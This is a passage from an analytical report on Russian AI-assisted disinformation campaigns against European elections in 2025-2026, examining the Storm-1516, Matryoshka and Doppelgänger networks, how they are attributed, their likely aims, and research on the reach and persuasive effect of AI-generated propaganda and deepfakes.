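Poland's best-known case did not coincide with an election. In December 2025, a TikTok account that had existed since May 2023 posted videos of AI-generated young women calling for Poland to leave the EU. Notes from Poland's *Poland calls for EU action against AI-generated TikTok videos calling for Polexit* (2025) reports that the account had posted unrelated videos in English until 13 December, when it took a Polish name. Polskie Radio, citing an analysis by the fact-checking service Konkret24, reported that the clips reached hundreds of thousands of views and were aimed at people aged 15 to 25.

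The deputy digital affairs minister, Dariusz Standerski, was more cautious than the government's spokesman about who was responsible, and said only that the scale "may suggest" an organised campaign. Someone running a covert operation might well take over an old account, but so might someone trying to make money from political outrage. The profile also carried a slogan associated with Grzegorz Braun, a radical-right politician who finished fourth in Poland's 2025 presidential election. In two polls that month, 25 per cent of Poles wanted to leave the EU, so plenty of Poles might have had reason to make the videos. The women in the clips spoke as ordinary young Poles, so the videos were not fake news reports.

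In October 2026, Magdalena Wilczyńska of NASK, Poland's state research institute for cybersecurity, warned that AI-generated influencers and fake accounts of candidates could appear before the parliamentary election due in autumn 2027. InternetUA reported that more than 6,000 people may stand, which would make impostors hard to spot. Her warning is reasonable, but it is a forecast. The following month, the Polish fact-checking association Demagog launched an appeal to protect the election. Its page, *Oni już tu są. Zobacz jak działają*, mentions more than 2,200 posts on X with the slogan "Russia is not my enemy", which received almost 24 million views in ten days. Anyone could have posted the slogan, and these figures do not measure false videos.

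Central Europe usually includes Poland, Czechia, Slovakia and Hungary, and many people also count Germany, Austria and Slovenia. Hungary had voted seven months before the statement, and Poland's parliamentary election was about a year away. Among the cases described here, Germany's state elections match the statement most closely, though the directorate could also have meant municipal elections.

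Two ISD counts suggest that Matryoshka targeted Germany more as 2026 went on. From 1 January to 7 May, ISD collected about 500 of the network's posts about all countries on four platforms, or just under four a day. The most frequent targets were Ukraine, France and Armenia. From 24 June to 1 September, ISD found 269 posts about the German elections on X alone, also just under four a day. If ISD searched equally thoroughly both times, posts about Germany were as frequent in the second period as posts about all countries had been in the first, but the comparison is rough because the first collection was a sample.

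The increase looks much smaller when one compares German elections with each other. Matryoshka posted 15 videos in three days in January 2025, or five a day, and Antibot4Navalny found 49 in the first week of the 2026 campaign, or seven a day. Both counts cover short bursts, and the network may have slowed down after either. Comparing an election with a quiet period would be misleading because false election videos become more common before any vote.

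The independent research is not enough to confirm the directorate's claim that false videos have increased across Central Europe, though the claim is plausible and the directorate may have data of its own. NewsGuard's totals are not limited to Central Europe or to elections. To confirm an increase, researchers would have to count false videos in the same countries, by the same method, before comparable elections, and include Czechia, Slovakia, Austria and Slovenia as well as Germany, Hungary and Poland.

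### The Baltic states and Spain

Between 30 July and 17 August 2026, accounts connected to Storm-1516 started or helped spread four falsehoods about the Baltic states. DFRLab's *Storm-1516 operation targets the Baltic states* (2026) found that the accounts cloned the websites and logos of reputable media, which does not require AI. DFRLab thought the operation was meant to undermine international trust in the three countries' ability to defend themselves and support Ukraine.

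Euronews' *Fake NATO deaths, Epstein claims and drones* (2026) reports that Russia-linked campaigns around elections in Estonia and Latvia focused less on candidates or the voting process than on security issues that concerned voters. A false report of dead NATO soldiers, for example, names no party but could still influence a voter who is deciding whether the government can keep the country safe. Researchers who search only for candidates' names can easily miss such stories.

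Spain held a snap general election on 29 November, ten days after the directorate's statement. Antibot4Navalny passed Matryoshka's videos to The Insider, which described them in *Russia’s Matryoshka bot network launches new campaign ahead of Spanish general election* (2026). A fake El País report blamed the country's housing crisis on sanctions against Russia and support for Ukraine. A video with the Euronews logo presented a Spanish railway disaster and student protests in France as further evidence of decline, although neither was related to aid to Ukraine.

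Other fakes told voters that it did not matter how they voted. One imitated an AFP report and claimed, without a source, that 71 per cent of Europeans did not believe elections could improve their economic situation. A forged cover of the French newspaper La Croix carried a photograph of Spanish voters and the headline "Elections Will Change Nothing". According to the text, one pro-Ukrainian political force would replace another.

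The network also attributed radical proposals to real economists. It claimed that Jordi Galí wanted Catalonia to become independent and Germany to be divided again, and that Xavier Sala-i-Martin wanted Spain to leave the EU. The Insider does not say whether the makers used AI for any of this. The forged covers all imitated French publications, and several of the fakes mentioned France and Spain together, so the operators may have been targeting more than Spanish voters. France was also due to hold elections in the following months.

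### What stays the same and what changes

The table gives one typical story for each campaign. In the last column, "targets" are the politicians or parties that the fakes attacked.

| Election | Operations | Typical false story | Techniques | How the targets fared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, February 2025 | Storm-1516, Matryoshka | Somebody destroys AfD ballots | Staged video, AI-written news sites | CDU/CSU came first, Greens lost votes |
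| Moldova, September 2025 | Matryoshka, Storm-1516 | President Sandu's execution | Fake images, some AI, polling-station footage | Sandu's party kept its majority |
| Hungary, April 2026 | Matryoshka, Storm-1516 | Magyar insults Trump | Stolen logos, fake sites, Facebook ads | Tisza won 138 of 199 seats |
| Armenia, June 2026 | Storm-1516, Matryoshka | Pashinyan refuses a statue of Jesus | Fake sites, stolen logos, AI voices | Pashinyan's party won 64 of 105 seats |
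| Estonia and Latvia, autumn 2026 | Storm-1516 and others | NATO soldiers die | Cloned sites and logos | Few stories about candidates |
| Spain, November 2026 | Matryoshka | Aid to Ukraine causes the housing crisis | Stolen logos, invented quotations | No single party attacked |

The most consistent feature of these campaigns is their use of false sources. Almost all of them used the name of a real news outlet or expert, or invented an outlet that sounded real, but only some used AI. The operators also reuse their websites. CheckFirst's *Noise without effect* (2026) identified 72 Storm-1516 websites, of which 56 had carried stories against Pashinyan. The operators had previously used seventeen domain names to target local elections in France.

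Storm-1516 tailors its stories to what worries people in each country. It told Armenians, who belong to one of the world's oldest Christian nations, that their prime minister was an enemy of the Church and was handing territory to the country's neighbours. In Hungary it used the fear of being drawn into the war, and in Spain it used worries about the price of housing. The Gnida Project told Paternoster that Storm-1516 often hires contractors who know the region and its language. The Hungarian videos, for example, had an unusual vertical format.

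The fakes also differ in which side they favour. In Moldova, Hungary and Armenia, Russia had an obvious opponent to attack. In Spain, the fakes dismissed both the government and its likely replacement as pro-Ukrainian. This seems to be a fallback for elections in which no likely winner would suit Moscow.

Much of the material is in English wherever the election takes place. Foreign journalists, members of the diaspora and American partisans are a better audience for English posts on X than voters in Armenia or Hungary. CheckFirst found that people in France who searched for Pashinyan's name on TikTok saw mostly hostile videos, some of them AI-generated. Accounts linked to the Kremlin posted some of these, and members of the Armenian diaspora and Azerbaijanis posted others.

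### Why the results prove little

Russia's preferred side lost in Moldova, Hungary and Armenia. CheckFirst inferred from the Armenian result that the operations had limited impact, and wrote that they "may be firing blanks at the ballot box". That may be true, but the results alone are not enough to establish it, because nobody knows how each party would have done without the videos.

Civil Contract's share of the vote fell from 54 per cent in 2021 to just under 50, according to Daily Sabah's *Armenians re-elect PM Pashinyan in nod to country's Westward tilt* (2026). The videos could have caused all or none of this loss, or even helped Pashinyan if voters resented Russian interference. Nobody can separate their effect from that of other events. Between the two elections, Azerbaijan retook the Karabakh region, whose ethnic Armenian forces Armenia had backed. Shortly before the vote, Russia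 banned imports of Armenian flowers, fish, wine and vegetables, which international observers called "direct pressure".

The elections are also not a random sample, because Russia has the most reason to interfere where its friends are in trouble. Its operations would therefore have a poor record even if they gained some votes every time. In Hungary, NewsGuard's analyst Alice Lee thought the Russians had stepped up their efforts because they had earlier assumed that Orbán was safe. If so, Orbán's weakness caused the campaign, and his defeat is little evidence of how well it worked.

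The AfD's rise in Germany is also weak evidence that the videos work. Anyone who credits Storm-1516 with the party's success would have to explain why the same operation failed in Hungary.

Even a tiny effect could matter in a close race. The Sahra Wagenknecht Alliance, which wants to end sanctions against Russia, missed the 5 per cent threshold for the German parliament in February 2025 by fewer than 10,000 votes out of almost 50 million. If it had won seats, Merz's coalition would not have had a majority. No opinion poll could detect a shift that small, about 0.02 percentage points. In Hungary, the videos could have swayed many times that number of voters without changing who governed.

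Russian disinformation may have aims other than deciding who wins an election. Botond Feledy, a Hungarian foreign policy expert quoted in EDMO's brief, thought people overestimate its effect on a single election and underestimate how years of it divide a society and spread conspiracy theories. A Spaniard who came to believe that elections change nothing might stay at home or vote as usual with less conviction, and the distribution of seats would not show which.

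## Who makes the videos, and for what purpose

The Ukrainian directorate blamed the videos on Russia's intelligence services. Researchers broadly agree that the campaigns serve Russian interests, but the evidence that the intelligence services are responsible for them varies greatly among Storm-1516, Doppelgänger and Matryoshka.

### Four levels of attribution

Someone who calls a video "Russian" may be making any of four claims:

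1. The content favours Russia. Watching the video is enough to establish this, but a sympathiser or someone selling clicks could have made it.
2. Russian speakers made it. The usual clues are slips of language, such as the Russian party abbreviation in a Spanish post about German candidates. Millions of Russian speakers live outside Russia, and many of them oppose its government.
3. The Russian state pays for it. Investigators need contracts, bank transfers or correspondence between officials and the makers, which they usually get from a leak or from secret sources.
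4. An intelligence service directs it. This takes evidence that a particular agency's officers gave orders or coordinated the work. Outsiders rarely see such evidence, so they mostly depend on what governments announce.

The public evidence for the three networks looks like this:

| Network | Favours Russia | Russian speakers made it | The state pays for it | An intelligence service directs it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
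| Storm-1516 | Yes | Yes, with foreign helpers | Yes, according to Western governments | The GRU supports it, according to the US and Germany |
| Doppelgänger | Yes | Yes | Yes, according to leaked correspondence | Not shown |
| Matryoshka | Yes | Very likely | Probably | Not shown |

A video can have a Russian client even if its English is perfect or its maker has never been to Russia. In March 2020, Facebook deleted a network of accounts that people in Ghana and Nigeria were running for clients in Russia. The operators posted mainly for Americans, about racial injustice and police violence, and some did not know what kind of work they were doing, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Bots Without Borders* (2026).

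Shared web infrastructure is harder to interpret than a bank transfer. *Attributing Russian Information Influence Operations* (Smith, Pamment and colleagues, 2026) examines a website that had published a false story about Ukraine deporting children to Spain. The site belonged to a foundation set up by Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late head of the Wagner mercenary group. Its owner had registered it as a private person, put it on a server with about 1,700 other sites and used free security certificates. Each feature also occurs on innocent sites, but Smith and colleagues thought they meant more in combination.

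How much the three technical clues should raise a reader's confidence that a site is run for the Russian state depends on whether the clues are independent. Suppose, using invented figures, that each clue is twice as likely on such a site as on any other. If the clues are independent, the ratios multiply to 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, and a reader who started at 50 per cent should move to 8/9, or 89 per cent. But anyone who wants a cheap, anonymous website is likely to make all three choices together. The clues then amount to little more than one, and the reader should rise only to about 67 per cent. The same problem affects any attribution that rests on a long list of small technical matches.

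Confidence labels can also mislead because their meaning varies between scales. Smith and colleagues compared several scales and found that a judgement with a 70 per cent chance of being right is "medium" on one and "high confidence" on Microsoft's. They published the study jointly with a Ukrainian government centre, so Ukraine has an interest here as well, although strict standards of proof make its own accusations harder to sustain.

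### Storm-1516 and the GRU

Germany has made the most direct accusation. On 12 December 2025 its foreign ministry summoned the Russian ambassador, Sergei Nechayev (Connor 2025, *Germany summons Russian ambassador over 'hybrid' attacks*). The ministry's spokesman, Martin Giese, said Germany could now "state definitively" that Russia had used Storm-1516 to try to influence and destabilize the federal election that February (Khera 2025). StratPost's *Berlin Accuses Russia of Cyberattack, Election Meddling* adds that German security agencies had reliable information that GRU-backed organisations were behind the operation.

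Giese said the same day that intelligence findings proved the GRU was responsible for an August 2024 cyberattack on German air traffic control. He was more careful about Storm-1516, blaming Russia as a whole and describing the GRU as a backer of the organisations involved. heise online's *Taming the Problem Bear* names two of these organisations, a "double-headed eagle" movement and a Moscow centre that is evidently the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, a think tank founded by the ultranationalist philosopher Aleksandr Dugin.

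A year earlier, on 31 December 2024, the US Treasury had imposed sanctions on the same think tank and its director, Valery Korovin, accusing them of directing and subsidising deepfakes about candidates in the American presidential election. The Treasury said that the GRU had coordinated and supported the think tank's operations.

VIGINUM, the French service that also investigated Matryoshka, described these findings and tried to check them in a May 2025 report published by its parent body, the SGDSN. It was confident that John Mark Dougan, a former Florida deputy sheriff who fled to Russia in 2016, set up and maintained the false news websites that carry most of Storm-1516's stories. VIGINUM linked at least 293 sites to this collection by their technical features. Dougan had registered at least 84 of the addresses on a single day in May 2024.

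The evidence for the GRU's role comes from a European intelligence service's documents, which the Washington Post reported on in October 2024. The documents identified Yuri Khoroshenky as an officer of GRU Unit 29155, which has a history of sabotage and attempted assassinations. According to the documents, he had financed and coordinated Storm-1516 since it began, had sent money to Dougan's bank account from April 2022, and regularly met Dougan and Korovin.

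VIGINUM looked for traces of this man. The programme of an October 2022 conference in Moscow, which Dougan and Korovin attended, listed a deputy director of the think tank with the same first name and a slightly different surname. VIGINUM then searched leaked Russian databases for the surname in the documents together with the patronymic from the programme, and found a man registered at the address of GRU headquarters. Journalists have identified other GRU officers through the same address. Even so, VIGINUM said it could not confirm that Khoroshenky or his unit was directly involved, and called Storm-1516 "potentially" coordinated by an intelligence service.

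The French Foreign Ministry's *France strongly condemns Russian actors and their intermediaries* (2025) goes further than France's investigators by stating flatly that Russia created Storm-1516 as part of its information war, but unlike them it does not mention the GRU. The EU sanctioned the think tank in July 2025 for orchestrating disinformation campaigns, according to the EEAS's *Russian hybrid threats*. It added Dougan to the sanctions list that December. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (CFSP) 2025/2572* (2025) justifies his listing by citing reports from Western authorities and independent investigators "suggesting he receives Russian support and direction".

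These four findings partly depend on one another. The EU relied on other people's reports, and VIGINUM repeated the American finding but could not verify all of it. The unnamed European service behind the Washington Post's documents may also belong to one of the governments that later made an accusation. Germany said it had used its own intelligence, so there are probably at least two separate bodies of evidence. Outsiders cannot inspect either in full.

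Storm-1516 also seems to have inherited people and methods from Prigozhin, whose Internet Research Agency in St Petersburg was the best-known Russian "troll farm". The operation appeared in August 2023, the month he died. VIGINUM found that Storm-1516 had paid at least 17 media outlets, many of them African, that Prigozhin's organisation had used before. Twice it also promoted websites that his former network had just created, which would have been impossible without coordination.

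The GRU therefore seems more likely to be financing and coordinating a mixed group of outsiders than having its own officers make videos. On a scale that Smith and colleagues adapted from research on cyberattacks, an operation is "state-coordinated" if a government coordinates third parties and gives them technical or tactical help, and "state-ordered" if the government commands them directly. The public evidence better supports calling Storm-1516 state-coordinated, though either description would roughly match what the Ukrainian directorate said.

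### Doppelgänger and the presidential administration

The best evidence about who gives orders concerns the Doppelgänger operation. *Putin's "Doppelgängers"* (Lyndell, 2026), an investigation for The Insider, draws on hacked correspondence between President Putin's executive office, the presidential administration, and a Moscow contractor, the Social Design Agency (translated by The Insider as "Agency for Social Design"). The administration's first deputy chief of staff, Sergei Kiriyenko, and the agency's head, the political consultant Ilya Gambashidze, set up Doppelgänger in 2022 to promote Russian narratives in "unfriendly countries".

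Lyndell describes hundreds of staff working under the administration's supervision. They include foreign ministry employees and graduates of MGIMO, the ministry's university, who write false stories in several languages. Designers make deepfakes, and political consultants use AI to identify the most sensitive issues in each country. One assignment from June 2024 was to produce material discrediting the Paris Olympics, such as guides to protecting oneself from terrorism and infections.

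The agency's files also contain reports on the Stars of David that appeared on buildings in Paris in the autumn of 2023. According to Lyndell, Russian agents painted them, and the operation's automated accounts then spread photographs of them.

Correspondence of this kind shows officials setting tasks and contractors reporting back, which the videos cannot show. But hackers can mix forgeries with genuine files, and journalists decide which messages to publish. In this case, other evidence supports the correspondence. A year and a half earlier, Šlerka had described leaked documents and recordings in which Gambashidze offered to influence the political mood of particular countries. A second company, Struktura, was supposed to register the web addresses, host the sites and run the automated accounts. Both companies are under EU and American sanctions.

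The published files link Doppelgänger to political officials and their contractors, which does not make it an intelligence operation. The presidential administration runs political projects at home and abroad and is not one of the *spetssluzhby* that the directorate accused. Intelligence officers may have helped with some of the work, especially the graffiti.

### Who invented Zelensky's yachts?

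It is not always clear which network ran an operation. In November 2023 a false story claimed that Zelensky owned two yachts worth $75 million. Lyndell attributes it to Doppelgänger because the Social Design Agency collected the American reposts in a folder about the "Doppelgänger group" that it intended for the presidential administration. VIGINUM lists the same story as Storm-1516's twelfth operation. Lyndell also reports that the English version appeared on DC Weekly, one of Dougan's websites, which supports VIGINUM's attribution.

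The agency may have commissioned the story and had Dougan publish it, or the two operations may have helped each other. VIGINUM found Doppelgänger's accounts spreading another Storm-1516 story, in which Zelensky bought a house from King Charles for £20 million, though it thought they had probably picked it up opportunistically. The agency may also have taken credit for someone else's success. The folder shows what the contractor wanted its client to see, so it is weaker evidence of who wrote the story than a draft or an order would be.

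Part of the trouble is that Western researchers invented the operations' names. They group videos by style, websites and accounts, while Russian officials presumably think in terms of budgets, contractors and departments. The groupings can differ between researchers. Šlerka, for example, at one point calls Operation Overload a variant of Doppelgänger, although most researchers use "Operation Overload" as another name for Matryoshka. In *Storm-1516 influencer network routinely promotes Russian drones*, the Gnida Project links Storm-1516 to both the GRU and the presidential administration. If that is right, the two may sometimes be behind the same operation.

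### Matryoshka has no confirmed owner

In August 2026 Weber wrote that nobody had established a definitive link between Matryoshka and the Russian state. But CeMAS researcher Julia Smirnova thought it very probable that the network was working for the presidential administration. She added that private companies specialising in digital marketing and political influence often carry out such operations. German security sources similarly told Reuters that month of central coordination from Russia through a network of companies.

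Weber also cites the Gnida Project's finding that Matryoshka is technically and operationally connected to Storm-1516. On its own, that would point to the GRU, while Smirnova's judgement points to Putin's political staff. Both could be right if the networks share contractors, or if both the GRU and the administration use Storm-1516. But a shared server or set of accounts does not show who gives the instructions, because people who rent out accounts may have several customers.

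Later findings have strengthened the case but not settled it. In September, Maristany de las Casas called Matryoshka "aligned with the Kremlin", which describes its content and behaviour, and urged Germany's intelligence services to start the official attribution process. In November, The Insider reported that the Social Design Agency's documents contained detailed instructions for making fake video reports in the names of Western media. The idea dated from 2022, a year before the first known Matryoshka clips. One proposal was a fake trailer for a Die Zeit investigation into an invented crime by Ukrainian teenagers in Germany.

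That is very close to what Matryoshka does, and The Insider concluded that the network uses the same methods. The agency may have started Matryoshka itself or passed the idea to another contractor. But anyone who had seen Doppelgänger's fakes could have copied them, and The Insider did not report any order, payment or progress report that mentions Matryoshka. The state most likely funds the network, which has worked office hours for three years without any visible income.

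The Ukrainian statement's most specific example, the German campaign, was the work of Matryoshka, the network for which public evidence of an intelligence service's involvement is weakest. The directorate may have information that nobody else has published. On the public evidence, "Russian intelligence services" fits Storm-1516, is too narrow for Doppelgänger and is unproven for Matryoshka. "The Russian state and its contractors" would have been a safer description.

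### What Russia says

Moscow has long denied interfering in other countries' elections, and its embassy in Berlin rejected the German accusations of December 2025. These denials have little value as evidence, because Russia would issue them whether or not the accusations were true. Prigozhin denied any connection with the Internet Research Agency for years, then boasted in 2023 that he had founded it.

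According to the SGDSN report, Storm-1516 spread a story in March 2024 that the US State Department was running Doppelgänger with the help of exiled Russian opposition figures. So one Russian operation was deflecting blame from another, or at least exploiting its notoriety.

A better defence, that enthusiasts and businesspeople make the videos on their own, is plausible for an anonymous TikTok account but fails for Doppelgänger, where officials set the tasks. For Storm-1516, it requires both the American and the German findings to be wrong. Some AI clips about the war do come from people acting on their own, and Russia has a long tradition of freelance propaganda. In *The Kremlin’s New Contractors*, Shekhovtsov (2025) divides Russia's early political warfare against the West into work that the state directed and initiatives that came from below.

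### Dividing Europeans or ending aid to Ukraine

The directorate said Russia aimed to split European societies and discredit politicians who support Ukraine. German officials emphasise the first aim. Associated Press' *Germany summons Russian ambassador over alleged sabotage, cyberattacks and election interference* (2025) quotes Giese as saying the goal was to divide society, stir up mistrust and weaken confidence in democratic institutions. Smirnova told Weber that Matryoshka's campaign was meant to set eastern and western Germans against each other and to harm particular politicians.

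VIGINUM thought that Storm-1516's main aim was to discredit the Ukrainian government, probably in the hope that the West would suspend its aid. Of the 77 operations it analysed, which ran from August 2023 to early March 2025, 35 attacked Ukraine, its leaders or people close to them. The most common story, which appeared in 14 operations, was that Zelensky and his circle had diverted Western aid or spent fortunes abroad. Their supposed purchases included a casino in Cyprus, a hotel in the ski resort of Courchevel and Hitler's mountain retreat.

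The other 42 operations, a small majority, attacked Western governments, public figures and members of the Russian opposition. At least 20 operations concerned elections. The subject of a video does not always show its purpose. For example, a false story that the American vice-presidential candidate Tim Walz had sexually abused someone was not obviously about Ukraine, but it could help the side more sceptical of aid to Ukraine.

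The leaked files are more direct evidence of intent. As early as 2022, one of Doppelgänger's objectives was to persuade Europeans to oppose sanctions against Russia. In its documents, the Social Design Agency proposed using Europeans' real problems to do this. Its staff were to pose as ordinary residents and write posts complaining about rising prices, migration and the cost of helping Ukraine. Everything in such a post can be true except the writer's identity. It is also hard to rebut, since prices may well have risen and many real residents are making the same complaints.

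In these instructions, division serves a policy aim. The operators connect existing grievances to Ukraine, so that people angry about rent or immigration come to blame military aid. Matryoshka's campaign in Spain made the connection openly. A fake France 24 report had the economist Jordi Galí calling for Catalan independence and a divided Germany so that smaller states could more easily resist Brussels over sanctions and aid to Ukraine. The clip about Xavier Sala-i-Martin combined a call to leave the EU with one to lift the sanctions unilaterally.

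The choice of victims supports this reading. In Germany, Matryoshka spared the two parties that want to end sanctions. In Hungary, both networks mostly helped Viktor Orbán, whose government was blocking EU money for Ukraine, although attacks on him would have been just as divisive. In both countries the operators behaved as if they cared more about policy towards Russia than about discord for its own sake.

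The evidence best supports the aim of ending aid and sanctions, but that is unlikely to be the only aim. Attacking one side of a close contest also divides a country, and a weaker EU would benefit Moscow even if the war and sanctions ended. Someone who wanted only to cut next year's aid would probably not call for Germany to be broken up.

### Proof for the paymaster

Neither aim explains why a network that wants to influence German voters writes to them in English, or why it sends its forgeries to the people most likely to expose them. The contractors' own motives make some of this easier to understand.

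The Carnegie Endowment article describes the Social Design Agency's routine as ordinary office work, in which staff picked a subject, produced and spread a text about it, and reported on their progress. When a prominent Western politician repeats a false story, the operation reaches that person's audience, and the contractor can prove its usefulness to its client in Moscow. The false story about yachts, part of a campaign against aid to Ukraine, achieved both in December 2023, when JD Vance, then a senator, asked on a podcast why Americans should lose Social Security benefits so that one of Zelensky's ministers could "buy a bigger yacht".

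Besides reposts by politicians, the agency's folder included efforts to debunk the yacht story, according to Lyndell. Even a fact-check that embarrasses the makers can therefore appear in a report to the administration as evidence that the West has noticed them. Maristany de las Casas similarly warned that publicly exposing Matryoshka can demonstrate its continued relevance "to those funding it". James Pamment, a disinformation researcher at Lund University in Sweden, told Šlerka that the operators expect people to ignore 95 per cent of their output. Their goal is for politicians, celebrities and neighbours to repeat a story, at which point they can claim success.

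If Matryoshka's operators report to a client in the same way, several of their habits make more sense. Bought views raise the figures they can report. English posts are easier for foreign journalists to find, and a smear from Armenia, reused in Germany with another politician's name, counts as new work but takes almost no effort. These habits may have other explanations, though. Bought views, for example, can also lead a platform's algorithm to recommend a clip. The evidence for the motive of impressing a client comes from the Social Design Agency, and nobody has published a comparable report by Matryoshka's makers.

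The people who spread the material may have simpler motives, such as money. One English-language account on X, @Alphafox78, admitted being paid for about ten posts of Storm-1516's stories, according to VIGINUM. The Gnida Project found that in January 2026 the operation's distribution network promoted a video that was in effect an advertisement for a Russian attack drone. The video was unrelated to any election and did little to divide anyone.

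A contractor's wish for another contract explains how the work is done better than it explains why anyone orders it. The administration would hardly have paid for years of fake news just to receive reports about it. It may want to end aid and sanctions by exploiting disputes within Europe, even if the people it employs care most about looking busy. The leaked files are good evidence of what officials ordered, since neither side had much reason to misstate that in private, but poor evidence of what the operation achieved, because the people who wrote the reports were being paid for success. After reading the correspondence, The Insider concluded that the team had failed more often than it had succeeded.

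## Whether the videos change opinions, votes or trust

The Ukrainian directorate accused Russia of trying to destabilize EU states but did not define "destabilize". Ordinarily, a country becomes less stable when its institutions stop working as they should, for example when losers reject an election result or people turn to violence. False videos could contribute to this in at least five ways, and each would leave different evidence.

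| Possible effect | What would count as evidence |
|---|---|
| Persuading voters | People who saw the videos vote differently from similar people who did not |
| Harming a candidate | Lost support, threats, or time and money spent on rebuttals |
| Wearing out fact-checkers | Hours of work lost, and other falsehoods that nobody checked as a result |
| Eroding trust in real news | Repeated surveys in which trust falls faster among people who saw the fakes |
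| Feeding false claims to chatbots | Chatbots present an operation's stories as true when people ask ordinary questions |

An operation can do harm in one of these ways without destabilizing anything. A false murder story can make a student candidate's life miserable while the state parliament keeps working normally. The evidence is also uneven. For example, newsrooms' emails document the burden on fact-checkers, but nobody has shown which other falsehoods went unchecked because of it.

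### How many people see the videos

Many of the German posts showed tens of thousands of views, and some more than 100,000, but Weber found few comments or shares. Pablo Maristany de las Casas, who investigated the campaign for ISD, told Weber that its impact was "really not that significant" and pointed to the artificial amplification. The operators would have less reason to inflate the numbers if the clips were spreading on their own.

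The Doppelgänger operation also failed more often than it succeeded, according to The Insider. Lyndell reports that the Republican congresswoman Marjorie Taylor Greene reposted the false story about President Zelensky's yachts, but even that story may not have changed what Congress did. The House of Representatives approved more military aid for Ukraine the following April, and it is unknown whether the story delayed the vote.

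Three German states elected parliaments in September 2026, but the five false stories that circulated most widely in Europe that month were about other subjects, according to fact-checkers' records in EDMO's *After Ceuta, disinformation fuels racism and religious intolerance* (2026): immigrant women supposedly queuing for free childcare in Amsterdam, floods in Nepal and Tibet, Ukrainians forced to the front, protests over fuel prices, and a controversy about the musicians Macklemore and Ed Sheeran. Only the story about Ukrainian conscription obviously suits Russia, and EDMO did not attribute it to anyone. EDMO thought people had probably shared the AI-generated flood videos to make money.

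The list gives no audience figures. It probably favours stories that cross borders, so a smear against a candidate in Saxony-Anhalt would be unlikely to appear on it. But the campaign to divide Germany, which was in English and imitated internationally known brands, did not appear on it either.

The best measurements of reach come from Canada. *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election* (Livernoche, Musulan and colleagues, 2025) covers 187,778 posts with images from X, Bluesky and Reddit in the week of the vote. Detection software classed 5.9 per cent of the images as deepfakes, a term the paper uses for any AI-generated image. In tests, the software caught 77.9 per cent of fakes and wrongly flagged 0.8 per cent of real images. Correcting for both errors gives (5.9 − 0.8) / (77.9 − 0.8), or about 6.6 per cent.

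Few people saw these images. On X they made up 7.9 per cent of the images but received only 0.5 per cent of the views, and politically harmful ones received 0.1 per cent. However, realistic fakes that resembled news pictures drew more views than most other political fakes, and counterfeit news videos imitate news in a similar way. Livernoche and colleagues did not study video, and they left out accounts with fewer than 100 followers, which would exclude many of Matryoshka's accounts. Their study shows that AI-generated political material can be common and still have a small audience, but it does not measure the audience for Russian operations.

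### From displayed views to voters

A view counter does not show how many voters a clip reached. A rough estimate is

*R* = *V* × *h* × *g* × *e* × *w* / *r*,

where *R* is the number of voters reached and *V* the number of views displayed. The table explains the other terms and applies the formula to a clip about a candidate in Saxony-Anhalt, using two sets of assumptions.

| Assumption | Cautious | Generous |
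|---|---|---|
| Displayed views (*V*) | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Share of views that come from people, not automated accounts (*h*) | 30% | 80% |
| Share of those views that come from Germany (*g*) | 10% | 50% |
| Share of the German views that come from voters in Saxony-Anhalt (*e*) | 3% | 10% |
| Share of those views long enough to take in the accusation (*w*) | 50% | 80% |
| Views per person (*r*) | 1.5 | 1 |
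| **Voters reached (*R*)** | **30** | **3,200** |

All of these percentages are invented, though some have a basis. The cautious figure of 3 per cent assumes that the state's residents, who make up between 2 and 3 per cent of Germany's population, are about as likely as other Germans to see the clip. The generous figure assumes that X's algorithm shows the clip more often to people interested in the state. The low figure for German views reflects the campaign's heavy use of English.

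The two results differ by a factor of more than 100, although both start from the same displayed view count. X could replace several of the guesses with data, but outside researchers cannot. The formula also leaves out people who hear the story from a friend or a news report, and they may outnumber those who watch the clip. Adding up the results for many clips would count some people more than once.

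### What happens when people read or watch

Experiments can show how a false story affects people who pay attention to it. Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024), in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, surveyed 8,221 American adults in December 2021. They took six articles from covert campaigns probably aligned with Russia or Iran and had GPT-3, a language model now long out of date, write three new articles on each subject. One claim was that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for a wall on the Mexican border.

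Among people who had not read an article on the subject, 24.4 per cent agreed with its main claim, compared with 47.4 per cent of those who read the original propaganda and 43.5 per cent of those who read GPT-3's version. The AI articles therefore raised agreement by about 83 per cent as much as the originals did. When a person improved the instructions and chose the best of the three versions, agreement rose to 52.7 per cent, higher than for the originals.

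*Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) studied a real operation that had switched to AI. DC Weekly, the website that had carried the yacht story in English, mostly copied other outlets' articles until 20 September 2023, when it began using GPT-3 to rewrite them. Parts of the instructions to the model were left in the published text, which revealed the switch. Afterwards, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day, on a wider range of subjects.

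Wack and colleagues then tested the site's articles about the war in Ukraine on 880 American adults, using ten published before the switch and ten published after it. Both sets moved readers towards the articles' claims, with no significant difference between them, and readers found the site equally credible. The site may have changed in other ways at the same time, but the result fits the evidence from video production that AI mainly makes propaganda cheaper. AI let the site publish more without making each article less persuasive.

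Neither of those experiments used video. For *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) made their own deepfakes so that no participant could have seen them before. In the first two of their three experiments, Americans watched a one-minute clip in which a fictional local official, John Carter, seemed to admit taking a bribe. They then rated whether he was guilty of a crime, from −3 (definitely not) to +3 (definitely yes). The second experiment had 275 participants, with 34 to 48 in each group.

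| What participants saw | Average rating of guilt |
|---|---|
| Video with noise over the confession | −0.29 |
| Deepfake, no warning | 2.14 |
| Deepfake, with a warning that deepfakes exist | 0.73 |
| Deepfake, with a warning that this video was one | 0.62 |
| Real video, no warning | 2.18 |
| Real video, with a false warning that it was a deepfake | 1.29 |

Without a warning, the deepfake was about as convincing as the real video. The specific warning reduced the gap between the deepfake and the noisy video by 1.52 of 2.43 points, or about 63 per cent. The rest of the gap remained even though most people given that warning said they thought the video was fake. In the first experiment, with 175 participants, those who saw the deepfake with a specific warning rated Carter's guilt 0.96 standard deviations higher than those who saw the noisy video, a large effect by the usual conventions.

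The third experiment gave similar results with 223 people in Britain and an AI-generated video of a vegan influencer confessing to eating meat. Across the three experiments, between 45 and 54 per cent of the people who had been warned and accepted that the video was fake still relied on it to judge the person guilty. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that some participants may have answered as they would about a character in a film, because the man they were judging was fictional.

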